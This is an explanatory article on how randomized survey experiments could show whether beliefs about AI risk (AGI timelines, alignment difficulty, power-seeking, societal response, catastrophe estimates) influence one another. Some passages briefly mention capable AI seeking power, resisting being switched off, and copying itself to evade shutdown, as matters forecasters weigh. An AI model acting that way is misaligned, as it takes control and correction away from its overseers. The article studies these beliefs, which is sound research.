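# Experiments that change one belief about AI risk and track the others

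## Why correlated beliefs about AI risk call for an experiment

Some researchers and forecasters think that future artificial intelligence (AI) could well cause a disaster on the scale of human extinction, and others think the danger is close to zero. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from both sides. The concerned side gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. People who disagree this much about the overall risk also disagree about narrower questions that bear on it, such as how soon very capable AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. Beliefs about these questions tend to be correlated, and people who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to think it dangerous.

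It is not obvious why beliefs about AI risk are correlated. People may reason from one belief to the next, a gloomy temperament may influence all of their beliefs, or they may have picked up the whole set from their friends. The explanation matters for resolving the disagreement, because settling one question would do much to settle the others only if people reason from one belief to the next. Researchers can help distinguish these explanations with a randomized experiment, in which they argue for one belief to a randomly chosen group of people and then see which other beliefs change.

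### The cruxes and the catastrophe estimate

A *crux* is a belief which, if it changed, would change a person's view of how dangerous AI is. Four come up repeatedly.

Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive are the easiest to put a number on. Forecasters usually ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most human work, though definitions vary. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about a system that beats highly skilled professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, assuming they do, gave 2050 as the date by which that agreement is as likely as not. The 59 respondents to *Survey of AI safety leaders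 on x-risk* (2026) gave a median of 2033, even though their definition also covered physical jobs.

The difficulty of alignment is how hard it is to make an AI system reliably pursue what people want. A separate question is whether AI would seek power. Many safety researchers expect capable systems to acquire resources and resist being switched off whatever their final goals, because both help achieve almost any goal. The last crux is whether governments, companies and the public would notice the danger and act in time.

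The *catastrophe estimate*, often called p(doom), is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. A common wording comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

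A person's beliefs about when AGI will arrive might affect their other beliefs about AI risk. Suppose Ana expects AGI in 2032 and thinks researchers need about fifteen more years to learn how to align it. She therefore gives a 60% chance that the first such systems will have goals nobody intended. If they do, she gives a 50% chance that they will seek power, and if they seek power, a 50% chance that society will fail to stop them. Multiplied together, these give a 15% chance of catastrophe. Now someone persuades her that AGI will come in 2055. She thinks researchers will have time to finish, so she lowers the chance of unintended goals to 20%. She also thinks governments will have time to prepare, so she lowers the chance that society will fail to stop power-seeking systems to 30%. Her estimate of catastrophe is now 3%. She has not changed her mind about how hard alignment is (it still takes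 fifteen years) or about how likely misaligned systems are to seek power.

Expert forecasters also associate faster AI progress with greater danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 10% if progress to 2030 is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. But these estimates are for hypothetical scenarios, and a forecaster who sincerely thinks rapid progress is more dangerous might still not change their overall estimate of the risk after coming to expect slow progress.

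### How the answers cluster

There is good evidence that worries about AI in general cluster, but less evidence that the cruxes do. Among the safety leaders, those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher catastrophe estimates, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.25), so dates account for only about 6% of the variation. With 59 respondents, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. The correlation may be weak partly because of who was invited, since nearly three quarters of respondents gave AGI at least even odds by 2035, and a correlation usually shrinks when most people answer alike. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found two clusters of opinion in a broader sample of 111 AI experts. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, and those in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent.

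Public surveys have larger samples but mostly cover worries. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Rethink Priorities, 2025), about 2,800 American adults rated statements about AI. People who agreed with one statement about risk tended to agree with the others, even when the statements were in tension. For example, those who thought AI was a serious danger to humanity were more likely to agree that ethical problems such as bias should take priority over speculative harms. Rethink Priorities suspects that this pattern reflects a broad tendency to worry about many AI risks at once.

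That tendency may reach beyond AI. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, sorted 5,255 American adults into four groups by their pattern of answers about AI. The most alarmed group, 29% of the sample, also rated speeding, drunk driving and other local road hazards as more severe than any other group did. A belief about rogue algorithms gives people little reason to change their view of drunk drivers, so inference is a poor explanation for this link. The differences were small, though. On a three-point scale where lower means more severe, the most alarmed group averaged 1.38 for speeding and the least concerned group 1.59. Some of that gap could come from people who tend to choose the ends of a scale.

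Swedish data suggest that beliefs about AI vary on two dimensions, whether people think it will go well and how much they think it will matter. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) divided 1,026 respondents into three groups. In one, with 42% of respondents, most people expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and superintelligent machines beyond human control, but about four in five also expected major medical breakthroughs. In the largest group, with 47%, few expected any of those three harms. The remaining 11% mostly expected AI to have little effect, good or bad.

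None of these surveys measured all four cruxes and the catastrophe estimate in the same people, so it remains uncertain how strongly the five are correlated.

### Three explanations

*Inference* means changing one belief because another belief that bears on it has changed. Ana does this when she lowers her catastrophe estimate because she now expects a later arrival date.

A *shared disposition* is a general tendency, such as pessimism about technology, that influences many beliefs. Someone who distrusts technology companies may find it easy to believe that AI is coming fast, that engineers will lose control of it and that regulators will act too late, without inferring any of these beliefs from the others.

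The third explanation is social. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), a founding study of public opinion, argued that a few people work out systems of ideas and everyone else receives them in "packages". Recipients learn which ideas go together, often without learning why. Converse's example was the American belief that communists are atheists, which most people held as a bare fact, like oranges being orange. The contents of a package can also change while each version seems natural to its holders. The American temperance movement had important allies on the urban left in the nineteenth century, but by Converse's day it seemed to belong with the small-town right.

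Something similar may happen among people who work on AI risk. One reader of the safety leaders' survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a cluster of ideas, asked them to read memos by prominent proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. The person who ran the survey partly agreed but thought the effect was modest, since many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

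The explanations are compatible, since a person might adopt a whole outlook from colleagues and later reason carefully within it.

### Why a one-time survey cannot choose between them

Converse also distinguished static from dynamic constraint, and the experiment depends on this distinction. *Static constraint* means that beliefs are correlated across people, so knowing one of a person's beliefs helps predict the rest. *Dynamic constraint* means that changing one belief changes another in the same person. A one-time survey measures static constraint, which all three explanations predict.

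More respondents or better statistics would not necessarily help. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved that quite different mechanisms can produce exactly the same pattern of answers. Take several yes-or-no beliefs and score each one *x* = +1 for the alarmed answer and −1 for the other. Let *s* be a person's total score. In the first mechanism, each belief pulls every other towards agreement, and the probability of a set of answers is proportional to

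exp(Σδᵢxᵢ + ½*s*²),

where δᵢ is the general popularity of the alarmed answer to question *i*. The term ½*s*² makes consistent sets of answers more common. No hidden trait appears anywhere in this formula. But a standard identity allows a substitution:

exp(½*s*²) = ∫ exp(*s*θ) φ(θ) dθ,

where φ is the bell curve. After the substitution, the probability of a set of answers is proportional to an average, over values of θ, of exp(Σ(δᵢ + θ)xᵢ). This second formula describes people whose beliefs have no influence on one another and who differ only in a single trait, θ, which raises or lowers all their answers together. One could call θ pessimism. The two formulas give every combination of answers the same probability, so no quantity of one-time survey data could favour either.

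Kruis and Maris add a third mechanism, selection. Unrelated beliefs become correlated if researchers study only people who passed through a filter that favours consistent sets of views. A conference or an online forum could easily be such a filter.

A survey does carry some information if influence runs along only a few links. Many pairs of beliefs will then be unrelated once the analyst holds the others fixed, a pattern that a single common cause would not produce. *Network Psychometrics* (2016) shows this difference in simulated answers to ten questions from 500 people. But four cruxes and a catastrophe estimate could all plausibly affect one another, so a survey of them may find few unrelated pairs.

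Following people over time is better, but real events rarely change only one belief. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model. A preview of that model also completed software tasks of about three hours with 80% success, which the median expert had forecast for around the end of the year. Anyone following the news could have revised both their arrival date and their view of how responsibly companies behave. If both beliefs changed that spring, we couldn't tell whether one had changed the other. Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, call such events compound treatments. They also warn against comparing people who followed an event with people who missed it, since the two groups probably differed beforehand.

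### What random assignment adds

A study could randomly assign half of its 2,000 participants to read an argument that AGI will arrive early. The other half, the control group, would read a text of the same length about restoring old bridges. Everyone would then answer the same questions on every crux and estimate the risk of catastrophe. No published experiment on AI risk appears to have quite this design.

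Chance alone decides who reads which text, so the two groups start out alike on average, with about the same share of pessimists and of people whose friends work in AI safety. Any difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce must come from the texts.

The control group needs to answer the same questions, since being asked can itself change beliefs. Converse describes an experiment in which McGuire scattered the parts of logical arguments through a long questionnaire for students. When the students answered it again a week later, their answers were more consistent, although nobody had pointed out the connections. When both groups answer the same questions, such effects occur in both.

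The arrival date is the *target belief*, the one belief that the message is written to change. The other cruxes and the catastrophe estimate are *non-target beliefs*, which the researchers measure but the message does not address. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Average answer | Bridge text | Early-arrival text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by 2035 | 30% | 42% | 12 points |
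| Chance that alignment takes over ten years to solve | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Chance that misaligned AI would seek power | 35% | 36% | 1 point |
| Chance that society responds too late | 50% | 54% | 4 points |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 10% | 13% | 3 points |

The 12-point difference in the first row is the *target effect*, the difference in the target belief between people randomly given the message and the control group. The message's effect on a non-target belief is a *spillover*, so the spillover on the catastrophe estimate is 3 points. The *spillover ratio* is the spillover divided by the target effect, both measured on the same scale, which here is 3/12, or 0.25. If the target effect were near zero, the study could not test dynamic constraint, because the message would have barely changed the target belief.

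Random assignment shows that the text caused the 3-point rise, but not how. To attribute the rise to inference from the arrival date, we have to assume that the message affects a non-target belief only through the target belief. This assumption, called the *exclusion restriction*, is easy to violate. An argument for early arrival might mention that companies are racing each other, which is a reason to doubt that society will respond well whatever the date. An ominous tone might make readers more pessimistic about everything. Someone who holds the beliefs as a package might take the text as a sign of what well-informed people now think, and change them all at once.

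An experiment that changes only the targeted belief is therefore easier to interpret than one that changes several. Coppock and Green point out that when a message changes several attitudes, researchers cannot firmly conclude that a belief system connects them, because the message may have changed each one directly. When only the targeted attitude changes, the case against dynamic constraint is much stronger, and they found something close to this in their own experiments on political opinions. For AI risk, a clear shift in expected arrival dates with no shift in catastrophe estimates would be strong evidence against the idea that people infer the danger from the date, provided the study was large enough to detect a modest effect on the catastrophe estimates.

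## What inference and a shared disposition each predict

Suppose a message persuades people that AGI will arrive sooner, and their catastrophe estimates rise by 3 points. If they inferred the higher risk from the earlier date, the size of each person's change should depend on what they already believed. Someone who thinks an early arrival would be disastrous should raise their estimate a lot, and someone who thinks the date hardly matters should leave it alone. If the message merely made everyone gloomier, the changes would not follow this pattern.

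### How far inference should move the estimate

Let C be a crux with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AGI arrives by 2035, and let D be an AI catastrophe. If a person's beliefs are consistent, their catastrophe estimate is a weighted average of two other probabilities:

P(D) = P(C) × P(D|C) + P(not C) × P(D|not C).

P(D|C) is the chance of catastrophe they would give if they learned that C was true, and P(D|not C) is the chance they would give if they learned it was false. Now let a message change P(C) while both of these conditional probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the old average from the new one leaves

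change in P(D) = change in P(C) × [P(D|C) − P(D|not C)].

Philosophers call this kind of updating *Jeffrey conditioning*, and *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* counts it among Richard Jeffrey's main contributions. Unlike the older rule, which covers only people who become certain of C, Jeffrey's rule also covers someone who goes from 30% to 42%, which is about the largest change we can expect from a short text. Nobody appears to have applied it to an experiment on AI risk, so the predictions derived from it below are new.

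The part in brackets is the *conditional gap*, or how much C matters to a person's view of the danger. Dividing both sides by the change in P(C) leaves only this gap, so it is also the spillover ratio that inference predicts. In the invented results for the early-arrival text, readers' estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 rose by 12 points and their estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose by 3. Inference could account for the whole 3-point rise if readers thought, on average, that catastrophe was 25 points more likely with an early arrival than with a late one.

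The Forecasting Research Institute gives two illustrative participants from its project with concerned and skeptical forecasters. Each has a crux that they think is 20% likely to come true, but the cruxes are different. The concerned participant's crux would be good news (an alignment breakthrough, say), and the skeptic's would be bad news (perhaps the discovery that an AI can copy itself and evade shutdown). The institute did not work out what would happen if a message raised P(C) to 40%, but its numbers are enough to do so:

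| | Concerned | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| P(D) if C is true | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| P(D) if C is false | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Conditional gap | −23.5 points | +2.96 points |
| P(D) when P(C) is 20% | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| P(D) when P(C) is 40% | 20.3% | 1.6% |

For the concerned participant, the calculation is 0.4 × 6.2% + 0.6 × 29.7% = 20.3%. Both people have shifted by 20 points on their crux, but the concerned participant should become less worried and the skeptic slightly more. The concerned participant's change is eight times as large in percentage points, though the skeptic's is larger relative to their starting estimate, which rises by more than half.

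People can also share a crux and differ in how much it matters to them. In the full report on the project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, asked about a theoretical solution to the alignment problem by 2030. Both groups gave it a 5% chance. The median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 2% with a solution and about 24% without one, whereas the median skeptic would stay at 0.1% either way. If an argument raised the chance of a solution to 25% in both groups, inference predicts that the concerned group would lower its estimates by about 4 points and the skeptics would not move. (These are group medians, so they only approximate any one person's gap.)

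The same formula applies to the other cruxes. Ana's catastrophe estimate was 15% when she expected AGI in 2032 and 3% when she expected it in 2055. Suppose she gives each date a 50% probability, and an argument raises the earlier one to 60%. Her probability that the first systems have unintended goals was 60% with the early date and 20% with the late one, so it should rise by 4 points. Her probability that society fails to stop power-seeking systems should rise by 2 points, and her catastrophe estimate by 1.2. She thinks misaligned systems are equally likely to seek power whenever they arrive, so that belief should not change. Inference therefore predicts *selective spillover*, in which a change in one belief shifts only the beliefs that the person thinks depend on it.

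Few people have such numbers in mind, so someone changing their belief by 2 points when the formula gave 4 is not a reasonable basis for rejecting inference. A looser version still makes the testable prediction that people should change their belief in the direction their conditional probabilities imply, and that those with wider gaps between these probabilities should change it more.

### When the conditional probabilities change too

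The formula assumes that the message leaves P(D|C) and P(D|not C) unchanged, a condition philosophers call *rigidity*. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey stated this condition for the simpler case in which someone becomes certain of C. Conditioning is right only if the update does not change how relevant C is to everything else. He didn't think this holds in general, and it will often fail for arguments about AI.

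An argument for early AGI might explain that today's chatbots need only a little more work. A reader could well conclude that AGI will come sooner and also that it will resemble chatbots, which they find fairly harmless. Their P(D|C) then falls as their P(C) rises. When the conditional probabilities change, the total change in P(D) has three parts:

- the change in P(C) times the old conditional gap, as before
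- the new P(C) times the change in P(D|C)
- the new P(not C) times the change in P(D|not C).

Only the first part is inference from the crux. The other two violate the exclusion restriction.

Rigidity can fail even when a message never mentions danger. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that participants could answer their question about conditional probabilities by considering only the effect of the crux itself, or by also considering what it would imply about the world. Most seem to have considered both. For example, new AI regulations might reduce the risk, but a government might pass them only because AI had become alarming, so a forecaster could sensibly be more worried after hearing that they had passed.

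Suppose Ben, reasoning this way, gives a 30% chance of catastrophe if strict regulation passes and 20% if it does not. He thinks regulation has a 20% chance of passing, so his overall estimate is 22%. He then reads that a routine budget deal will probably carry the rules through, and raises the chance of regulation to 40%. If his conditional probabilities stayed fixed, his estimate should rise to 24%. But a budget deal is not evidence of a frightening incident. If Ben thinks that regulation passed in this way would cut the risk to 15%, then half of his 40% carries a risk of 30% and the other half a risk of 15%, so his estimate should fall to 21%.

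Ben has reasoned well, but an analyst who relied on his original answers would conclude that he had not. The researchers could guard against this by asking both groups for their conditional probabilities after the message as well as before it. If the message group's later answers differ from the control group's, the formula's prediction no longer applies to that message. The researchers could also word the crux to include the reason given in the message, for example "if regulation passes as part of a budget deal".

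A smaller difficulty comes from how researchers obtain the numbers. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for P(D|not C). They calculated it from the participant's overall estimate, P(C) and P(D|C), which makes the conditional gap equal to

[P(D|C) − P(D)] / [1 − P(C)].

This requires one fewer question, but it magnifies errors when someone thinks the crux is nearly certain. At P(C) = 90%, the formula divides by 0.1, so rounding P(D|C) by one point changes the gap by 10 points.

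### What a shared disposition predicts

The standard way to describe a shared disposition is a *common-factor model*. For each belief *i*,

xᵢ = λᵢθ + uᵢ.

Here *x*ᵢ is how alarmed a person's answer is, and θ is their level on the disposition. The *loading* λᵢ is how strongly that belief reflects the disposition. The term *u*ᵢ covers everything else that affects the belief, including the person's specific reasons for it. No belief influences any other in this model. If the researchers measure everything in standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary) and the *u*'s are unrelated, the correlation between two beliefs is the product of their loadings. For example, if an expectation of early AGI had a loading of 0.4 and a catastrophe estimate had a loading of 0.7, their correlation would be 0.28, about as strong as the one among the AI safety leaders.

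What a message does to the other beliefs depends on which part of the model it changes. A narrow argument, perhaps a dry account of trends in computing power, might raise only the *u* for arrival dates. A frightening one might raise θ, and then every belief moves in proportion to its loading. Most real messages probably do some of both. In this invented example, the narrow message raises the target's *u* by 0.3 standard deviations, the broad one raises θ by 0.3, and the mixed one raises *u* by 0.3 and θ by 0.1:

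| Belief | Loading | Narrow message | Broad message | Mixed message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI will come early (target) | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Society will respond too late | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| AI will cause a catastrophe | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| A nuclear plant will melt down | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

Under a shared disposition, the narrow message changes only the target belief, even though all four beliefs are correlated. This is the main difference from inference, under which even the narrowest argument for early AGI should also change the other beliefs of anyone who thinks the date matters. The mixed message is harder to interpret, because a study that measured only the first and third beliefs would find a clear effect on the target and a modest spillover, which inference would also produce.

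The broad message moves the catastrophe estimate more than its own target, and inference cannot easily do that. A conditional gap is a difference between two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1, and nobody who follows Jeffrey's formula can change P(D) by more percentage points than P(C). If the average catastrophe estimate rises by 6 points while the average target belief rises by 4, something besides inference from the target must be at work. (This assumes that the message pushes nobody's target belief the wrong way, since such people would pull the average target effect down.)

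A study with several non-target beliefs can also check whether they move in proportion to their loadings. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (2020) develops two formal tests of whether a common factor drives the answers. One relies on estimates of how strongly each answer reflects the factor, and it requires at least three measured beliefs and assumptions such as the independence of the *u*'s. The other doesn't need those estimates, and an AI risk experiment could run a similar test with two broad messages. If both messages act only through θ, and one moves the catastrophe estimate twice as far as the other, it should also move every other belief twice as far, whatever the loadings are.

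The table includes a nuclear meltdown because the date of AGI has little bearing on it. If an argument for early AGI makes people more worried about meltdowns, they are unlikely to have inferred this from the date. But this check detects a disposition only if the disposition is broad enough to cover the unrelated danger. A question about meltdowns could detect a general pessimism about technology, which a question about volcanic eruptions would probably miss. If people instead have an attitude towards AI alone, neither question would detect it.

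The social explanation creates a similar problem. Someone who holds their views on AI as a package might change them all together, but their view of nuclear power would stay the same unless it belonged to the package. So if people's views of an unrelated danger don't change, that rules out general pessimism as the explanation, but not a package of views or a narrower disposition.

### Which causal diagrams survive each result

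Coppock and Green approached the same problem by diagramming every way a message could affect two attitudes. Each diagram has four parts: the message, the target attitude, a non-target attitude, and a belief system that the researchers cannot observe. The message may affect any of the other three. The belief system may affect both attitudes, and the target attitude may affect the non-target one.

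They make three assumptions. First, nothing else in the diagram influences the message, which random assignment guarantees. Second, the non-target attitude does not affect the target attitude, and neither attitude affects the belief system. Third, if the belief system affects one attitude, it affects both. That leaves five arrows, or pairs of arrows, that may be present or absent, and so 2⁵ = 32 possible diagrams. In their *Supplementary Materials* (2020), they sort all 32 by the result each would produce.

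If the message changes only the target attitude, three diagrams remain possible. In all three, the message acts directly on the target, and no arrow runs from the target to the non-target attitude. In one of them, a belief system shapes both attitudes, but the message does not change it. For AI risk, this diagram describes a narrow argument in the common-factor model. A target-only result is therefore evidence against inference but not against a shared disposition, which may still explain why the beliefs were correlated before the experiment.

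Six diagrams remain possible if the message changes only the non-target attitude, and in all six the message affects that attitude directly. Coppock and Green suspect that researchers who get this result have usually mislabelled the target. If a text about AGI dates doesn't change when people expect AGI but raises their estimates of catastrophe risk, it was probably, in effect, an argument about danger.

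Another six remain possible if neither attitude changes. These technically rule out any effect through a belief system, but Coppock and Green call that conclusion "somewhat hollow" because the message had no effect to transmit.

The other 17 diagrams all predict that both attitudes move. The message can reach the non-target attitude directly, through the belief system, or through the target attitude, and a single diagram may include all three routes. Coppock and Green use the term "dynamic constraint" only for effects that pass through the belief system, which occur in 8 of the 17.

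Inference corresponds to the arrow from the target to the non-target attitude. That arrow appears in 10 of the 17 diagrams Coppock and Green list, and in only 3 is it the sole route by which the message reaches the non-target attitude. Coppock and Green do not report these counts, but they can be derived from the list. The counts are not probabilities, because some diagrams are far more plausible than others, but they show that a researcher learns little about inference merely from seeing both beliefs move.

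Their supplement also considers a case in which an attitude changes first and the belief system follows. Someone persuaded that AGI is close might become gloomier about technology in general, and the gloom might then raise their catastrophe estimate. The exclusion restriction holds in this case, because the message affects the estimate only through the target belief, but the person has not inferred danger from the date. So even a message that directly changes only the target belief cannot establish inference by itself. Asking people to estimate an unrelated danger as well would help, because the gloom should affect that estimate too.

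The assumption about backward effects is also doubtful for AI. A person who becomes more worried about catastrophe may expect governments to slow development, and therefore predict a later date for AGI. Consistent reasoning can also produce backward effects, because if C makes D more likely, learning that D is likely is a reason to believe C. For the institute's illustrative skeptic, the probability of the crux is about 67% if a catastrophe happens and 20% if none does. An argument that raised their catastrophe estimate by 10 points, without changing those two figures, should raise the probability of the crux by nearly 5 points. So a message that argues directly for catastrophe can also test for inference, with the cruxes as its non-target beliefs.

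### When opposite inferences cancel

If only the target belief moves on average, that counts against inference only if opposite effects on different people are not canceling out. Rosenberg and colleagues found a crux on which such effects might cancel. They asked what participants would think if AI produced economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Of the 11 concerned participants, 5 would become more worried and 6 less worried. Some forecasters thought such growth would be a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful systems. One pointed out that if humanity had survived such a year, it would already have lived through the arrival of AGI.

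Suppose the five have a conditional gap of +12 points and the six a gap of −10 points (the project did not report these figures). A message then raises everyone's probability of transformative growth by 20 points. By Jeffrey's formula, each of the five raises their catastrophe estimate by 2.4 points and each of the six lowers theirs by 2 points. The changes sum to 5 × 2.4 − 6 × 2 = 0, so the average spillover is zero even though all eleven drew an inference.

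Averages can also mislead when some people are easier to persuade than others. Coppock and Green object to their own experiments that the people who changed their target attitude may have been those whose attitudes were least connected. In a study of AI risk, people whose whole view of the danger rests on the date have probably thought hard about it, and a short text may not change their minds much.

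Suppose half the sample has a conditional gap of 40 points and the other half a gap of zero. The message moves the first half's target belief by 2 points and the second half's by 18. The average target effect is 10 points and the average gap is 20, so multiplying the averages gives an expected spillover of 2 points. The true figure is 0.4 points, because the first half changes its catastrophe estimate by 0.8 points and the second half doesn't change its estimate at all. An analyst who expected 2 points might wrongly conclude that people had failed to reason from the date.

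To avoid both errors, researchers can calculate a prediction for each person by asking for their conditional probabilities before they read a message. They can then test whether the message changes the catastrophe estimate more among people with larger gaps between those probabilities. Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt, in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect dynamic constraint*, similarly used network methods to predict which other political attitudes would change, and by how much. Asking for conditional probabilities has the advantage that each person describes their own reasoning, whereas a network based on correlations across people may partly reflect a common factor.

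### When people infer only if prompted

People may accept that one belief bears on another and still not make the connection while answering a survey. *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* models this by assuming that searching through one's other beliefs takes effort. In the model, inconsistent beliefs cause discomfort that grows with the square of the inconsistency, and people search only when the discomfort outweighs the effort. A cue that points out the connection makes the search easier, so it can produce spillover where there would otherwise be none, although the accompanying experiment did not clearly find this.

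The original model treats two beliefs as inconsistent when they differ, which does not suit AI risk because a person can consistently give early AGI a 60% chance and catastrophe a 5% chance. A better measure of inconsistency is the distance between someone's current catastrophe estimate and the one that Jeffrey's formula implies. In the illustrative example, that distance after the message is 4.7 points for the concerned participant and 0.6 points for the skeptic, so the squared distance is about 60 times as large for the concerned participant. If revising takes both the same effort, the concerned participant may well revise their estimate while the skeptic leaves theirs unchanged.

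On this account, spillover has a threshold. A message with a small effect on the target belief might produce no spillover, while one three times as strong might produce a lot. A null result after a weak message would then be weak evidence of what people would do if something changed their minds.

Coppock and Green tested a more forceful prompt on political opinions. They found people who had contradicted themselves about government spending, pointed out the contradiction to a random half of them, and then asked about other kinds of spending. An AI risk study could similarly remind participants that they had thought catastrophe more likely if AGI came early, and that they now expected AGI sooner than they had before.

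If people change their estimates only after such a reminder, they probably accept the inference but do not make it unprompted, though they may just want to look consistent to the researchers. The size of the change can help separate these possibilities. Someone who is reasoning should move further when their conditional gap is wider, while someone who only wants to look consistent might make a small adjustment in the right direction whatever the gap.

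### Matching results to explanations

No published study appears to set out these patterns for AI risk, so those in the table are derived from the two models and from Coppock and Green's diagrams. The table covers cases in which the message clearly changed the belief it targeted.

| Result | Inference | Shared disposition | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective spillover that matches each person's stated conditional probabilities | Expected | Not expected, unless loadings happen to match the gaps | The message argued for some of the other beliefs directly |
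| Uniform spillover, with every AI belief becoming more alarmed roughly in proportion to its loading | Expected only if people think every belief depends on the target | Expected if the message changed the disposition | People took the message as a sign of what informed people think |
| No spillover | Not expected, unless the gaps are near zero | Expected if the message was narrow | Opposite inferences cancelled, or the study was too small |
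| Spillover onto an unrelated danger | Not expected | Expected if the disposition is broad enough | The tone led people to give higher numbers to everything |
| Spillover only after a reminder to be consistent | Expected if people rarely make the connection unprompted | Not expected | People wanted to look consistent |

The first row is the best evidence for inference, but it can mislead if everyone's conditional gap has the same sign. People with high catastrophe estimates often have wide gaps, since an estimate of 0.1% leaves little room for a wide one. Their estimates can also move more when their mood changes. If a gloomy text multiplies everyone's odds of catastrophe by 1.22, a person at 25% rises to about 29%, and a person at 1% rises to only 1.2%. The people with wide gaps would move furthest, as inference predicts, although nobody had inferred anything. Researchers can reduce this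 problem by comparing people who started with the same catastrophe estimate but have different gaps.

A crux that divides people, like transformative growth, gives a sharper test. If a message convinces the eleven concerned participants that such growth is coming, inference predicts from their earlier answers which five will become more worried and which six less worried. A gloomier mood, or a general impression that experts are now more alarmed, would make all eleven more worried. If the analyst reverses the sign of the change for people with negative gaps before averaging, the average spillover in the invented example goes from zero to about 2.2 points.

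This test requires asking people for their conditional probabilities before they read the message. The drawback is that these questions draw attention to the connection between the beliefs and may prompt an inference people would not otherwise have made.

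## Writing the messages and the questionnaire

A study's wording causes many of the problems that can make a spillover hard to interpret. If a text about AGI dates also frightens people, or the questionnaire nudges them towards consistent answers, later analysis cannot fully separate these effects from the effect of reasoning from one belief to another.

### Keeping a message to one crux

Imagine a researcher who wants to persuade people that AGI will arrive early. Here is an invented text that would give readers reasons to change several beliefs at once:

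> AI companies are racing to build machines that can outthink us. Each new model surprises even the engineers who made it. At this pace, AI that outperforms professionals at nearly all office work could be here by 2035, long before anyone has learned to control it.

A cleaner text keeps to the date:

> AI systems could once complete only office tasks that take a person a few minutes. Later they could complete tasks that take an hour, and some can now complete tasks that take a day. If this trend continues, AI could outperform professionals at nearly all office work by 2035.

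In the first text, the race between companies bears on how well society will respond, and the surprised engineers are a reason to think alignment is hard. Readers who believe the last clause, that AGI will come before anyone can control it, don't have to infer anything from the date. If catastrophe estimates rose by 3 points after this text, any of these claims could have caused the increase. Content that bears directly on a non-target belief is called *leakage*.

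People who write a text are poor judges of its leakage, because they already know what it is supposed to be about. Independent raters can help. The researchers recruit people who will not take part in the main study, tell them nothing about the hypothesis, and give each of them one text at random. It would not be useful to ask whether the text makes AI seem more dangerous. A rater might say yes after inferring danger from the early date, which is exactly what the main study tries to detect. A better question is "Suppose you already knew that this kind of AI would arrive by 2035. Would the text give you any further reason to think that it will be hard to control?" Raters answer a version of this for each non-target belief. The results might look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

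| Raters who see a further reason to think that | Leaky text | Clean text | Bridge text |
|---|---|---|---|
| alignment is hard | 71% | 12% | 6% |
| misaligned AI would seek power | 38% | 11% | 5% |
| society will respond too late | 64% | 9% | 6% |

The bridge text is included because some raters will say yes whatever the text says. With 100 raters per text, the standard error of the difference between 12% and 6% is about 4 percentage points. A pilot of this size would easily detect the leaky text, but it could not rule out small leaks in the clean one.

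The raters should include people who worry about AI and people who don't, since a phrase that seems neutral to one group may alarm the other. They should also rate how anxious the text made them, to check whether its tone is ominous. If a text names safety researchers who expect AGI by 2035, a participant who tends to accept or reject views about AI together may adopt the researchers' other views along with the date, so it is safer to describe the evidence without naming anyone.

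### Facts that readers fill in

A text can change beliefs about things it doesn't mention. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) had 3,080 Americans read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some learned that it was a democracy and others that it was not. They were then asked about ten background features of the country. The simplest version of the text mentioned none of these features, yet the two groups gave different answers on all ten. People who had read about a democracy were more likely to think the country was rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States.

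These are sensible guesses, since real democracies often have these features. But they make it hard to know whether people object to attacking a democracy or to attacking a rich ally. Two versions of a text are *information equivalent* if they leave readers with the same beliefs about the background. Dafoe and colleagues say that assuming information equivalence is closely related to assuming the exclusion restriction. They found that researchers showed any awareness of the problem in only 14% of the scenario-based survey experiments they reviewed.

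An AI risk study has a looser requirement. Dafoe and colleagues wanted the effect of democracy alone, so any inference from democracy to wealth was unwanted. In an AI study, the researchers hope to measure the inference from an early date to unprepared governments. The unwanted inferences are those readers draw from the particular argument for that date, rather than from the date itself. For example, the clean text above describes AI that works for a day at a time, and some readers may conclude that such systems are hard to supervise.

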